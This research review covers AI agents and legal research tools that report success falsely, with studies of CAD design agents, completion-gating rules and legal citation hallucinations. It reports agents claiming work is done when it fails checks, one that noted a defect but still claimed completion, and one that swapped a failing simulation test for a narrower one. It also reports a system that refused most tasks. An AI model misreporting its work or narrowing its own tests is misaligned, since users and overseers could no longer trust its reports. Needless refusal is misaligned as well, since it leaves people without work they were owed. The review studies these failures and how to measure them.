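
| Model | All steps that failed | Steps that failed despite an unreserved report of success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

When Claude Opus 5.5 reports success without reservation, the chance that the step failed drops from 43% to 26%. The same kind of report from Grok 4.7 gives almost no indication of whether the step failed. Claude Opus 5.5 named a problem in 68% of its failed steps, while each of the seven models from other companies did so in at most 37%. Opus 5.5 also sorted the reports into categories, though it did not see which model had written a report or whether the step had passed. When it sorted a sample again, it gave the same label 94.5% of the time.

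Some of these false reports do not reflect a lapse by the agent. In 18 of the 69 projects, the agent had to make code faster than a reference solution without knowing the required speed. In most of the failures in that group, the code produced correct output but missed the speed threshold, which the agent had no way to check.

In other projects the agents did run tests, but often ones they had written themselves. If an agent misreads the specification, its tests contain the same mistake and pass. *FeatureArc* (2026) found that the results of such tests showed little about whether the code worked. Agents' code passed the hidden tests in 52.9% of cases when their own final tests had passed, and in 47.9% when their own tests had failed.

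Zeng and colleagues found that successful runs differed from failed runs of the same steps mainly in what the agents checked their work against. In one run of a project to build software for encrypted connections, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code against only one existing program and failed. In a successful run, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent test suite from material on the machine, ran it and fixed the bugs it exposed.

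## Design agents that must measure a part before calling it finished

Mechanical parts allow a more independent check than tests an agent writes for itself. In computer-aided design (CAD), an agent can write a program that builds a part as a three-dimensional solid, and geometry software can measure its exact dimensions. Rodrigues and colleagues gave agents these measurements and used the same software to grade the finished parts. A picture is a much weaker check. *CAD-bench*, a separate benchmark of 17 tasks, describes designs that render properly and resemble the requested object but fail the mechanical requirements.

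### Tasks and arrangements

The study has 13 tasks with 122 requirements that a program can check. In five tasks, the agent designs a part with one main feature, such as a washer, and in six it designs a part with several, such as a stepped shaft. In the other two, it changes existing code, for example to enlarge a hole while keeping the part's volume under a limit. Each requirement has a published tolerance, so a part that is very slightly off still passes.

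Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max attempted every task three times in each of three arrangements, which gives 156 attempts per arrangement:

- **One attempt.** The model writes the code once and says whether the part is done, before anyone has run the code.
- **Measurement loop.** A program runs the code and returns the solid's overall size, volume and center of mass, and the radius, position and length of each cylindrical feature. It gives neither the required values nor a verdict. The agent has four turns, plus one to confirm. If it sends new code together with "done", the program returns the measurements and replies "Your DONE was not accepted yet".
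- **Planner, coder and checker.** One model plays all three roles. The planner lists the steps, the coder writes the program, and the checker compares the measurements with the specification and either passes the part or asks for changes. The coder and checker have up to three rounds.

A silent failure here is a valid solid that the agent calls done although it fails at least one requirement.

### What the measurements changed

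Some of the counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | One attempt | Measurement loop | Planner, coder, checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that met every requirement | 100 | 121 | 96 |
| Claims of completion | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| Correct claims | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Claims about code that built no valid solid | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct parts not claimed | 2 | 0 | 11 |
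| Coverage | 98% | 81% | 57% |
| Claim precision | 64% | 96% | 96% |

With a single attempt, the agents claimed success almost every time. With the loop, they claimed it 81% of the time, and no correct parts were lost because every attempt without a claim had failed.

The loop did not reduce the number of valid but wrong parts. The paper's totals imply 22 or 23 such parts among the single attempts and 26 or 27 in the loop, where the agents declined to call at least 21 of them done. Silent failures fell because the measurements helped agents recognize wrong parts they had failed to repair. The additional successes coincided with a drop in attempts whose code built nothing valid, from 33 or 34 to 8 or 9.

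Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. When Rodrigues and colleagues matched attempts by model, task and repetition, the loop removed 18 silent failures and created one. If the loop made no difference, each of these 19 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of

$$2\times\frac{1+19}{2^{19}}\approx 0.00008$$

This treats the attempts as independent, although attempts at the same task tend to fail together. Resampling whole tasks instead gives a wider but still positive range for the reduction, from 3.8 to 19.2 percentage points.

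### The rule about claiming

The loop adds measurements and a rule about when an agent's "done" counts. To separate their effects, Rodrigues and colleagues ran another 156 attempts with the same feedback but their original rule, which let an agent send new code and declare it done in the same message.

| | Original rule | Measurement must precede the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | 14 | 5 |
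| Claim precision | 68% | 96% |
| Parts that met every requirement | 64% | 78% |

The evidence on silent failures is borderline. If the rule had no effect, a difference at least as large as 14 against 5 would occur 5.6% of the time (p = 0.056), just above the conventional cutoff of 5%. Qwen had more silent failures under the new rule (two) than under the original (none). The Sonnet and Qwen runs with the original rule were also done three months after the runs they were compared with. Haiku and DeepSeek together had 10 silent failures under the original rule and 3 under the new one.

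The difference in claim precision is far too large to be chance, but much of it comes from failures that a user would notice. If the agents claimed all 100 of their correct parts under the original rule, the reported precision implies that they also made 48 wrong claims. Only 14 of those were silent, so in the other 34 the code built no valid solid.

Rodrigues and colleagues go slightly too far in attributing the improvement to the rule rather than the feedback, because the rule also determines whether an agent sees the feedback. Under the original rule, agents produced correct parts 64% of the time, the same as with a single attempt, which suggests that many finished before the measurements could help them. The comparison shows that offering measurements is not enough if the agent can skip them, but not that a rule about when to call a part finished would help an agent that had nothing to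 measure.

### A bushing with half a bore

An agent can also receive a measurement that shows a fault and still call the part finished. One task asked for a flanged bushing, which is a sleeve with a collar at one end and a hole (the bore) through its whole length. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a bushing 30 mm long with a bore that stopped after 15 mm. The program reported the bore's length, and the agent noted in its final reply that the bore was half as long as required. It still ended the reply with "done" and a stated confidence of 0.60.

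The attempt counts as a silent failure because the agent claimed completion. A person who read the whole reply would have found the warning, but software that only looked for the word "done" would have passed the part on to the next step.

A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have stopped this bushing, but not an L-shaped bracket that Haiku declared done with 0.95 confidence even though it failed its depth, volume and center-of-mass checks. A program that compared the measured 15 mm with the required 30 mm would have rejected the bushing regardless of what the agent wrote. Someone first has to turn the written specification into numbers the program can check, as the researchers did for their 122 requirements.

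### A separate checker

The checker was about as precise as the loop, but its 89 claims included only 85 correct parts, while the loop delivered 121 correct parts. The checker had just one fewer silent failure, so a user would prefer it only if they considered one silent failure worse than losing 36 correct parts.

Most of the lost coverage came from the coder, which never built a valid solid in 53 of the 60 failed attempts. Rodrigues and colleagues think the coder crashed more often because it received the checker's instructions instead of the geometry software's raw output. The checker also held back 11 correct parts and caught only three that were valid but wrong.

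The researchers also had each role list the dimensions the part should have, to test whether disagreement between roles would reveal a bad part. Disagreement predicted failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.86, but the number of rounds did so just as well (0.87). On a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement averaged 0.107 for parts that were valid but wrong and 0.105 for correct parts, which is practically the same. When one model plays every role, the roles can agree on the same mistake.

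### Stated confidence

For three of the four models, seeing the measurements improved how well stated confidence separated correct parts from failed ones. The AUROC columns measure this separation.

| Model | Silent failures of 39: one attempt | Loop | Checker | AUROC: one attempt | Loop | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | no failures | 1.00 |
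| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Qwen's stated confidence was 1.0 almost regardless of the result, so its AUROC fell to about chance. Qwen's success rate in the loop was still 95%, up from 85% with a single attempt. An agent can therefore use measurements well and still give a useless estimate of its own reliability.

Across all models, the expected calibration error fell from 0.32 with one attempt to 0.09 in the loop and 0.11 with the checker. Part of this improvement is easy to achieve, because an agent whose code has just crashed has an obvious reason to report low confidence. When Rodrigues and colleagues looked only at attempts that produced a valid solid, the checker's AUROC was 0.68. That figure is based on just seven wrong parts, but these are the parts that a user most needs the agent's reported confidence to identify.

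### Errors in the grader

A silent-failure rate is only as accurate as the program that decides which parts are wrong. The study's first grader was too lenient. It checked that holes existed but not how deep they were, so it accepted an 8 mm thick plate in which Haiku had made holes 5 mm deep instead of all the way through.

After an engineering review, Rodrigues and colleagues added several checks, including ones on hole length, bolt-hole spacing and center of mass. They then regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. Seventeen of the 18 were silent failures, so the original grader had missed more than a third of the 48 silent failures in that collection.

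A grader can also be too strict, so a mechanical engineer judged 81 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample contained all 31 silent failures from the main experiment, all 25 parts that were wrong but not claimed, and 25 parts that had passed. The engineer agreed with the grader on 83% of the parts. Cohen's kappa was 0.64, below the researchers' own target of 0.8.

Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned the L-bracket. Its specification gave a base of 60 × 40 mm and an upright wall 8 mm thick, but did not make clear whether the wall stood within the 40 mm or added to it. The grader required a total depth of 40 mm, while the engineer accepted 48 mm. An agent that made the bracket 48 mm deep had arguably followed the instructions. This task produced 13 of the 31 silent failures, and the engineer would have passed nine of those 13.

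Leaving out the L-bracket raises kappa to 0.87 and lowers the silent-failure rates to 11.1% with one attempt, 1.4% in the loop and 0% with the checker. On the remaining tasks, the engineer also passed three parts that the grader had counted as silent failures. Accepting those three verdicts would change the rates in the full experiment only slightly, to 12.8% with one attempt and 2.6% in the loop.

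The choice of tolerances matters less. Halving every tolerance changed no verdict. Quadrupling them turned 7 of the 22 silent failures among single attempts into passes, but none in the other two arrangements. Most of the errors were therefore large, such as a missing recess or a wall in the wrong place.

Graders for other kinds of agents have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) audited 82 tasks of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task, and found that 27 of the graders accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts it examined were wrong, because the grader rejected a valid solution or the task was broken. If a developer used such a grader to decide when an agent may report success, any wrong results it accepted would become silent failures, and rejecting right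 results would reduce coverage.

### Cost and limits of the study

The loop used an average of 2,821 input tokens per attempt, 13 times as many as a single attempt, and about twice as many output tokens. It used roughly 31,000 extra input and output tokens for each silent failure it avoided, which cost much less than machining a wrong part. It also produced 21 more correct parts.

Thirteen tasks are enough to compare the arrangements but not to estimate how often agents fail in ordinary design work. Two tasks, the L-bracket and a plate with recessed holes, account for 19 of the 31 silent failures, so a different selection could give quite different rates. The parts are also standard and probably common in training data, so unusual parts might be harder. The engineer who judged the sample is a co-author, although he had not written the specifications or the grader. Each arrangement used only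 one version of its prompt.

The main results include no model from OpenAI or Google, because a run with GPT-5.5 was not completed. The researchers had predicted that better models would make fewer loud errors without becoming much less prone to silent ones, but the results from the four models do not support this. With one attempt, 37% of the parts that DeepSeek called valid were wrong, as were 31% of Haiku's, compared with 10% for Sonnet and 8% for Qwen.

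*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that could run code, inspect its designs and revise them. It met all the listed requirements in all 12 tasks that started from a written description, and 11 of the results passed a check for valid solids. However, some designs had gaps where parts should join or lacked a connection needed to transmit motion. The requirements did not cover these faults, so an agent could truthfully report that it had met every requirement and still deliver a mechanism that did not work.

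Other faults appear only when someone changes the design. Astra rebuilt 11 existing models in an editable form, and six were sound enough for Zou and colleagues to test by changing one dimension at a time. Of 60 changes, 52 worked. In one case, making a housing deeper closed its holes. Astra's revisions corrected some errors and introduced others. The longest run took 3 hours and 41 minutes.

### Tasks without an exact measurement

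The rule that an agent must measure its work before calling it finished extends most easily to tasks whose results a program can inspect. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet and declared itself finished after eight. A separate component checked the cells, rejected the claim and accepted it only when all 21 were full. This check covers only part of the task, because a full cell can still contain the wrong city.

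Answers drawn from a database allow a stricter version. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) lets an agent finish only if it names the record behind each value in its answer and a program can recompute that value. In runs that began with incomplete evidence, agents under an existing controller finished with unsupported answers in 40 of 66, while agents under this rule never did. Agents under the rule gave supported answers in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 under the controller, but used about 4,700 more tokens per run. The tasks were synthetic. The rule also guarantees only that an answer follows from the record, so a false entry, such as a forged confirmation from an online shop, can still lead to a wrong answer.

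A rule that only blocks claims can make an agent stop too early. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) had agents decide how strong a conclusion the evidence in public records supported, for instance whether a report of a software vulnerability was ready for investigation. An agent that could read the requirements reported unjustified conclusions in 26.7% of 480 tasks. A program that recorded each check and blocked unjustified conclusions reduced this to zero, but the agents then settled for weak conclusions and scored 30.1 out of 100. When the program also showed which checks remained and ran any the agent had skipped, the score rose to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks.

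Ordinary software is harder, because someone first has to decide which tests would show that a change works. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) has a language model turn a goal into steps, each with a test that must run and pass. Deng proves that a run can't end in false success if no test passes wrongly, the agent can't bypass the tests, and the tests together cover the goal. StateFlow, a comparison system, also works through steps but does not make success depend on a test.

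| 1,050 runs each | Goal-Autopilot | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims of success | 85 | 293 |
| False claims of success | 10 | 263 |
| Claim precision | 89% | 53% |
| Coverage | 9% | 53% |

With a penalty of one point for each false claim, Goal-Autopilot would win 75 points to 30, even though it completed far fewer tasks. But in 750 runs on real software problems, it solved nothing and reported 745 of the runs as unfinished. In most of its unfinished runs, a preliminary audit had rejected the plan before the agent began work. Its low rate of false success therefore comes more from refusing tasks than from testing results.

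Most of the remaining risk is that the tests will not cover the goal, which is Deng's third condition. In an earlier trial without the audit, a weak model planned tests for "hellopy.py" when the goal specified "hello.py". In another case, the goal listed several kinds of unsafe file path that the program had to reject, and the model reduced them to a single test. The agent passed the tests and reported success, but the software did not meet the goal.

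No single measurement can show whether a machine with moving parts works. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents design 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps and alarm clocks, and tested the designs in a physics simulator. The table shows how many designs passed an independent final test.

| What the agent had to work with | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
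| Requirements only, with checks of its own choice | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Tests of every required function, reporting pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
| The same tests, with measurements and reasons for failure | 22 | 19 |

The study counts working designs and does not report how often agents falsely claimed success, but its results show that much depends on who chooses the tests. With only a simulator, Astra tested an alarm clock's timekeeping and striker separately, but never tested whether the alarm could be set, ring and be stopped while the clock kept time. In the finished design, a wheel collided with the alarm lever. When the simulation gave invalid numbers for a ratchet screwdriver under load, Grok replaced that test with a shorter one that left two required functions unchecked.

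Detailed feedback mattered as well as coverage. When agents learned only whether each test had passed, Astra completed no designs and Grok completed eight. Astra delivered partial results early in some runs, so some of its designs were unfinished rather than faulty. Even with detailed feedback, both models failed on more than half of the mechanisms when they had one attempt at each. Grok solved 36 of the 46 when it had up to eight attempts at each and could consult records of its earlier attempts. A design that passes in simulation can still jam when built, because friction and manufacturing errors may differ from the simulator's assumptions.

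## Legal research tools that retrieve their sources

A legal answer can cite documents that a reader can open, although it has no dimensions that a program can measure. In retrieval grounding, a program searches for relevant documents to serve as outside evidence, and a language model writes its answer from them. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal research companies in the United States, have sold tools of this kind since late 2023.

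### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a lawyer asks when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. Under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, states could not place an undue burden on access to abortion before a fetus was viable. The US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Federal courts now ask only whether an abortion law has a rational basis. A research tool typically handles the question in four steps:

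1. It turns the question into a search, either by picking out keywords or by computing an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
2. It ranks passages from its database by how closely they match the question.
3. It puts the best matches into the model's prompt, together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer with links to the passages.

A common way to compare the embedding $q$ of a question with the embedding $d$ of a passage is the cosine of the angle between them:

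$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The score measures how alike two texts are, and a value of 1 means that their embeddings point in the same direction. Unless the developer adds other information, the score does not reflect which court wrote a passage or whether the passage is still law. Thirty years of opinions applying *Casey* can therefore rank as high as the opinion that overruled it.

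*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI presented the outdated undue burden standard from *Casey* as current law. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned, but relied on that case's description of *Casey*. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave the same outdated answer. The articles it cited discussed the change in the law, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title, so in this case the search had found the right information and the model had failed to use it.

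### Where a silent error can enter

The search can return the wrong source. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. They also asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case decided by another judge, probably because one of the parties was called William Luther.

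A search can also miss the source that matters. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law. Finding the right source required some of the legal analysis that the search was supposed to support.

Even a relevant case may no longer be good law. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches from a case called *Arturo D.* as valid, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*

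Finally, the model can misread a source that the search correctly returned. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's main research service, generated a claim that the Supreme Court had established a rule about fraudulent loans in *Robers v. United States*, although the court had ruled the opposite. Another Westlaw answer presented a promise by a defendant, the company behind the online game Second Life, as the court's position.

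Such errors are harder to spot than an invented case. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will find nothing, or a different case under that citation. The citation to *Robers* leads to the right case, so a quick check would seem to confirm the answer. To find the error, the lawyer has to read the opinion and separate the court's ruling from the arguments it describes. To catch the error about *Arturo D.*, they also have to know which decisions came later.

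### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance, so they could not pick questions after seeing the tools fail. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise.

They graded each answer for correctness and, if it was correct, for grounding. An answer was correct if everything in it was true and relevant, even if it was incomplete. A correct answer was grounded if its key statements cited valid sources, misgrounded if the sources did not support them or did not apply, and ungrounded if it had no citations. For example, a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, and misgrounded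 if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.

The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives accurate answers as a share of all answers except the incomplete ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Accurate among complete answers |
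|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 79% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 56% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 54% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate but differ greatly in coverage. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers and often had no answer.

*Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026) reports that GPT-4, without any search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three legal tools hallucinated less, but the two from Thomson Reuters did so partly because they answered fewer questions. When those two did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The comparison may also favor the legal tools, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

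Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which often found useful sources but misread them.

Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, this safeguard made errors harder to find, because it left the false statement in place but removed the citation that would have warned the reader.

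A fourth evaluator graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them on 85%. The rates are enough to refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, but they are not estimates for ordinary legal work, because the questions were deliberately hard.

### The companies' replies

The study's first version left out Westlaw AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that this version still quoted a company executive's claim that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in that product. TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI* reported that critics also objected to the study's comparison of unlike products. Thomson Reuters then gave the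 researchers access. The criticism of the first version was fair, but the new results were worse for the company, because Westlaw hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When it released a new version of its tool, it said it did not promise perfection, only that the linked citations were hallucination-free. By this definition, a citation is hallucination-free if it links to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

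The study's age is now a stronger objection. It appeared in a journal in 2025, but its tests took place between March and May 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) argues that nobody should use the results against current products. That is right about the percentages, but the types of error have not disappeared. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

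### Tests since 2025

Later studies used different questions and often different products, so they do not show how much the original tools have improved. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the first study, is the closest to a retest. It tested the features that LexisNexis and Westlaw sell for comparing laws across all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. It also tested STARA, a research tool that some of its authors developed.

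| Tool | Accuracy | Share of existing provisions found | Share of reported provisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw answered yes too often. For example, it treated laws on deductions for child support as permission to recover overpaid food stamps. Lexis+ AI mostly erred by missing provisions, a silent failure because nothing in the list of states the lawyer gets shows that others belong on it. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

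The answer key came from government lawyers and was incomplete. STARA appeared to report 181 provisions that did not exist, but 135 of them were real and missing from the key. Correcting for this raised its accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, although a check of three questions suggested that few of Westlaw's apparent errors were real provisions missing from the key. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut from its queries the background they gave the other tools.

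General chatbots have caught up with specialized tools on some questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, which could search the web. They averaged 76% for the quality of their sources, compared with ChatGPT's 70%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 71% for accuracy. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lost them points for missing details.

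These scores include partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. Each question also named the jurisdiction to search, which made retrieval easier. The larger problem is that companies could withdraw before publication, as vLex did, and that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never joined, so the study offers no evidence about the most widely used tools.

*Legal Research Bench* (October 2026) counts an answer as correct only if it reaches the right legal conclusion and its citations are sound. This is stricter than partial-credit grading, which can still award points for a good answer with a bad source.

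### Long answers and small error rates

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, counted errors both by claim and by answer. They built eight systems from four language models and two search methods: BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which uses embeddings. They split each answer into claims and labeled a claim faulty if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. The table shows four of the systems on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

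| System | Claims per answer | Faulty claims | Answers with a faulty claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B with E5 | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with E5 | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

If each of $n$ claims is faulty with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contains at least one faulty claim is

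$$1-(1-e)^n$$

This gives about 24% for GPT-5 with keyword search, close to the measured 20.1%. Mixtral's claims were faulty three times as often, but it made a third as many claims, so a user would get a faulty answer about equally often from either model. Answer length may also explain part of Westlaw's high rate in the Stanford study, where its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

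Changing only the search method raised GPT-5's rate of faulty answers from 20.1% to 36.2%. For GPT-4 the same change lowered the rate, so neither method is better in general. On questions about a national civil code, the eight systems' rates ranged from 8.3% to 45.8%. The paper also reports a rate for contradicted claims alone, but for some systems it is higher than the rate for all faulty claims. That would be impossible if both counts used the same labels, so the split between contradicted and unsupported claims is unreliable.

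In an additional set of 142 questions written by hand, those with a false premise produced many errors, but in the Stanford study the tools did best on such questions. Grading may explain part of the difference, since Magesh and colleagues also accepted a refusal that mentioned a lack of relevant sources.

### Answers with and without a search

Retrieval helps most when the answer is a specific detail that a model is unlikely to remember, such as the volume and page number of a case. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) asked 21 models to supply legal citations from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100.

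OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 system card gives error rates for longer factual texts that models wrote without web browsing. OpenAI measured lower rates on all three tests when the models could browse.

| Test | GPT-5 Thinking, no browsing | With browsing | o3, no browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
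| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing removed about three-quarters of the errors on FActScore, which consists of biographies, but only about a quarter of o3's errors on general concepts. Biographical details are the kind of arbitrary fact that may appear only once in training data. GPT-5 Thinking without browsing made fewer errors than the older o3 with browsing, so the model still matters. These error rates are per claim, and at a rate of 1%, an answer with 50 independent claims has a 39% chance of containing at least one error.

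Web search also introduces problems with sources. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The study found a significant issue in 45% of the answers (EBU, 2025). A BBC/EBU toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Attributions were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy.

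Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem. Search Engine Journal reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. The study shows that web access does not guarantee sound attribution, but the products have changed since then. A missing attribution is also less serious than a false one, because the reader can see that it is missing.

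### Checking each sentence against its source

A program can check the citations after the model has written its answer. It extracts each citation, any quotation and the statement the citation is meant to support. It then looks up the case, compares the name and searches the text for the quotation. Matching names and quotations is mostly mechanical. A language model usually does the last step, deciding whether the passage supports the statement, and it can misread the passage just as the first model can.

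In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) assembled 1,300 short texts and tested such checkers on 390 of them. Most of the texts were excerpts from court briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers had planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other texts were language models' statements about what a court had decided. The checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

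| Checker | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right | False flags per 100 errors in the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 41% | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% | 20 |
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58% | 37% | 100 |

Search tools raised the share of errors that GPT-5 found by 26 percentage points, but it still missed 17% of the statements that misrepresented a case. Weaker models missed about half of these statements. GPT-5 also missed 47% of wrong page references, and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) similarly found that models accepted citations to the right case but the wrong page.

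Some of these failures came from gaps in the evidence. About a fifth of the opinions that the checkers retrieved had no usable text or page numbers, which are often available only from commercial databases. A missing record is weak evidence that a case does not exist, but among 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

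False alarms would be a bigger problem in careful legal work, where errors are rarer than in the test, so a larger share of flags would be wrong. Checking is also slow. GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt had only two citations, and it often ran out of steps before it finished. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. The checker still found more than ten real mistakes that human lawyers had missed in the original briefs.

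Checking each sentence against its source would still pass the answer about undue burden, because the cited case does describe the *Casey* standard. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that a checker should also test whether the source has authority for the place, date and court in question. This test requires a record of later decisions, which CourtListener does not provide.

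Retrieval removes many errors that come from missing knowledge, and a database lookup can catch most invented cases. The remaining errors are in choosing and interpreting sources, and a link to a real source can make them more convincing. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, also warns of arguments that harm the client. Such an argument could cite valid cases and describe them accurately, so only someone who knows what the client needs would recognize the harm.

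## Human review: court filings, experiments and one assistant's failures

A lawyer who signs a brief is supposed to have checked the cases it cites. False citations in court filings are therefore a test of human review under fairly good conditions, because the reviewer is a trained professional and a database search would expose most invented cases.

### One brief and the people who handled it

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawsuit against an insurer in a federal court in California, is unusually well documented because the lawyers had to explain under oath how the errors got into their brief. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to manage disputes over evidence, described the sequence in an order of May 2025:

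1. A lawyer at the firm Ellis George used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to produce an outline for the brief, which included false citations.
2. He sent the outline to K&L Gates, a larger firm on the same side, whose lawyers worked the material into the brief. They did not know that it came from AI, and they did not ask.
3. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.
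4. Wilner looked up some of the cases because he wanted to read more, and could not find two of them. He asked K&L Gates about those two.
5. The firm removed the two citations and returned a revised brief, which still contained at least six errors from the AI tools.
6. Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, and only then did he learn that they had used AI.

The lawyers at K&L Gates had the skills and the databases to find the errors, but they assumed the outline was a colleague's research. When Wilner named two false cases, they corrected only those two, although they should have checked all 27 citations. Wilner wrote that the false authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and had nearly ended up in a judicial order. He threw out the brief, denied the request it supported and ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100.

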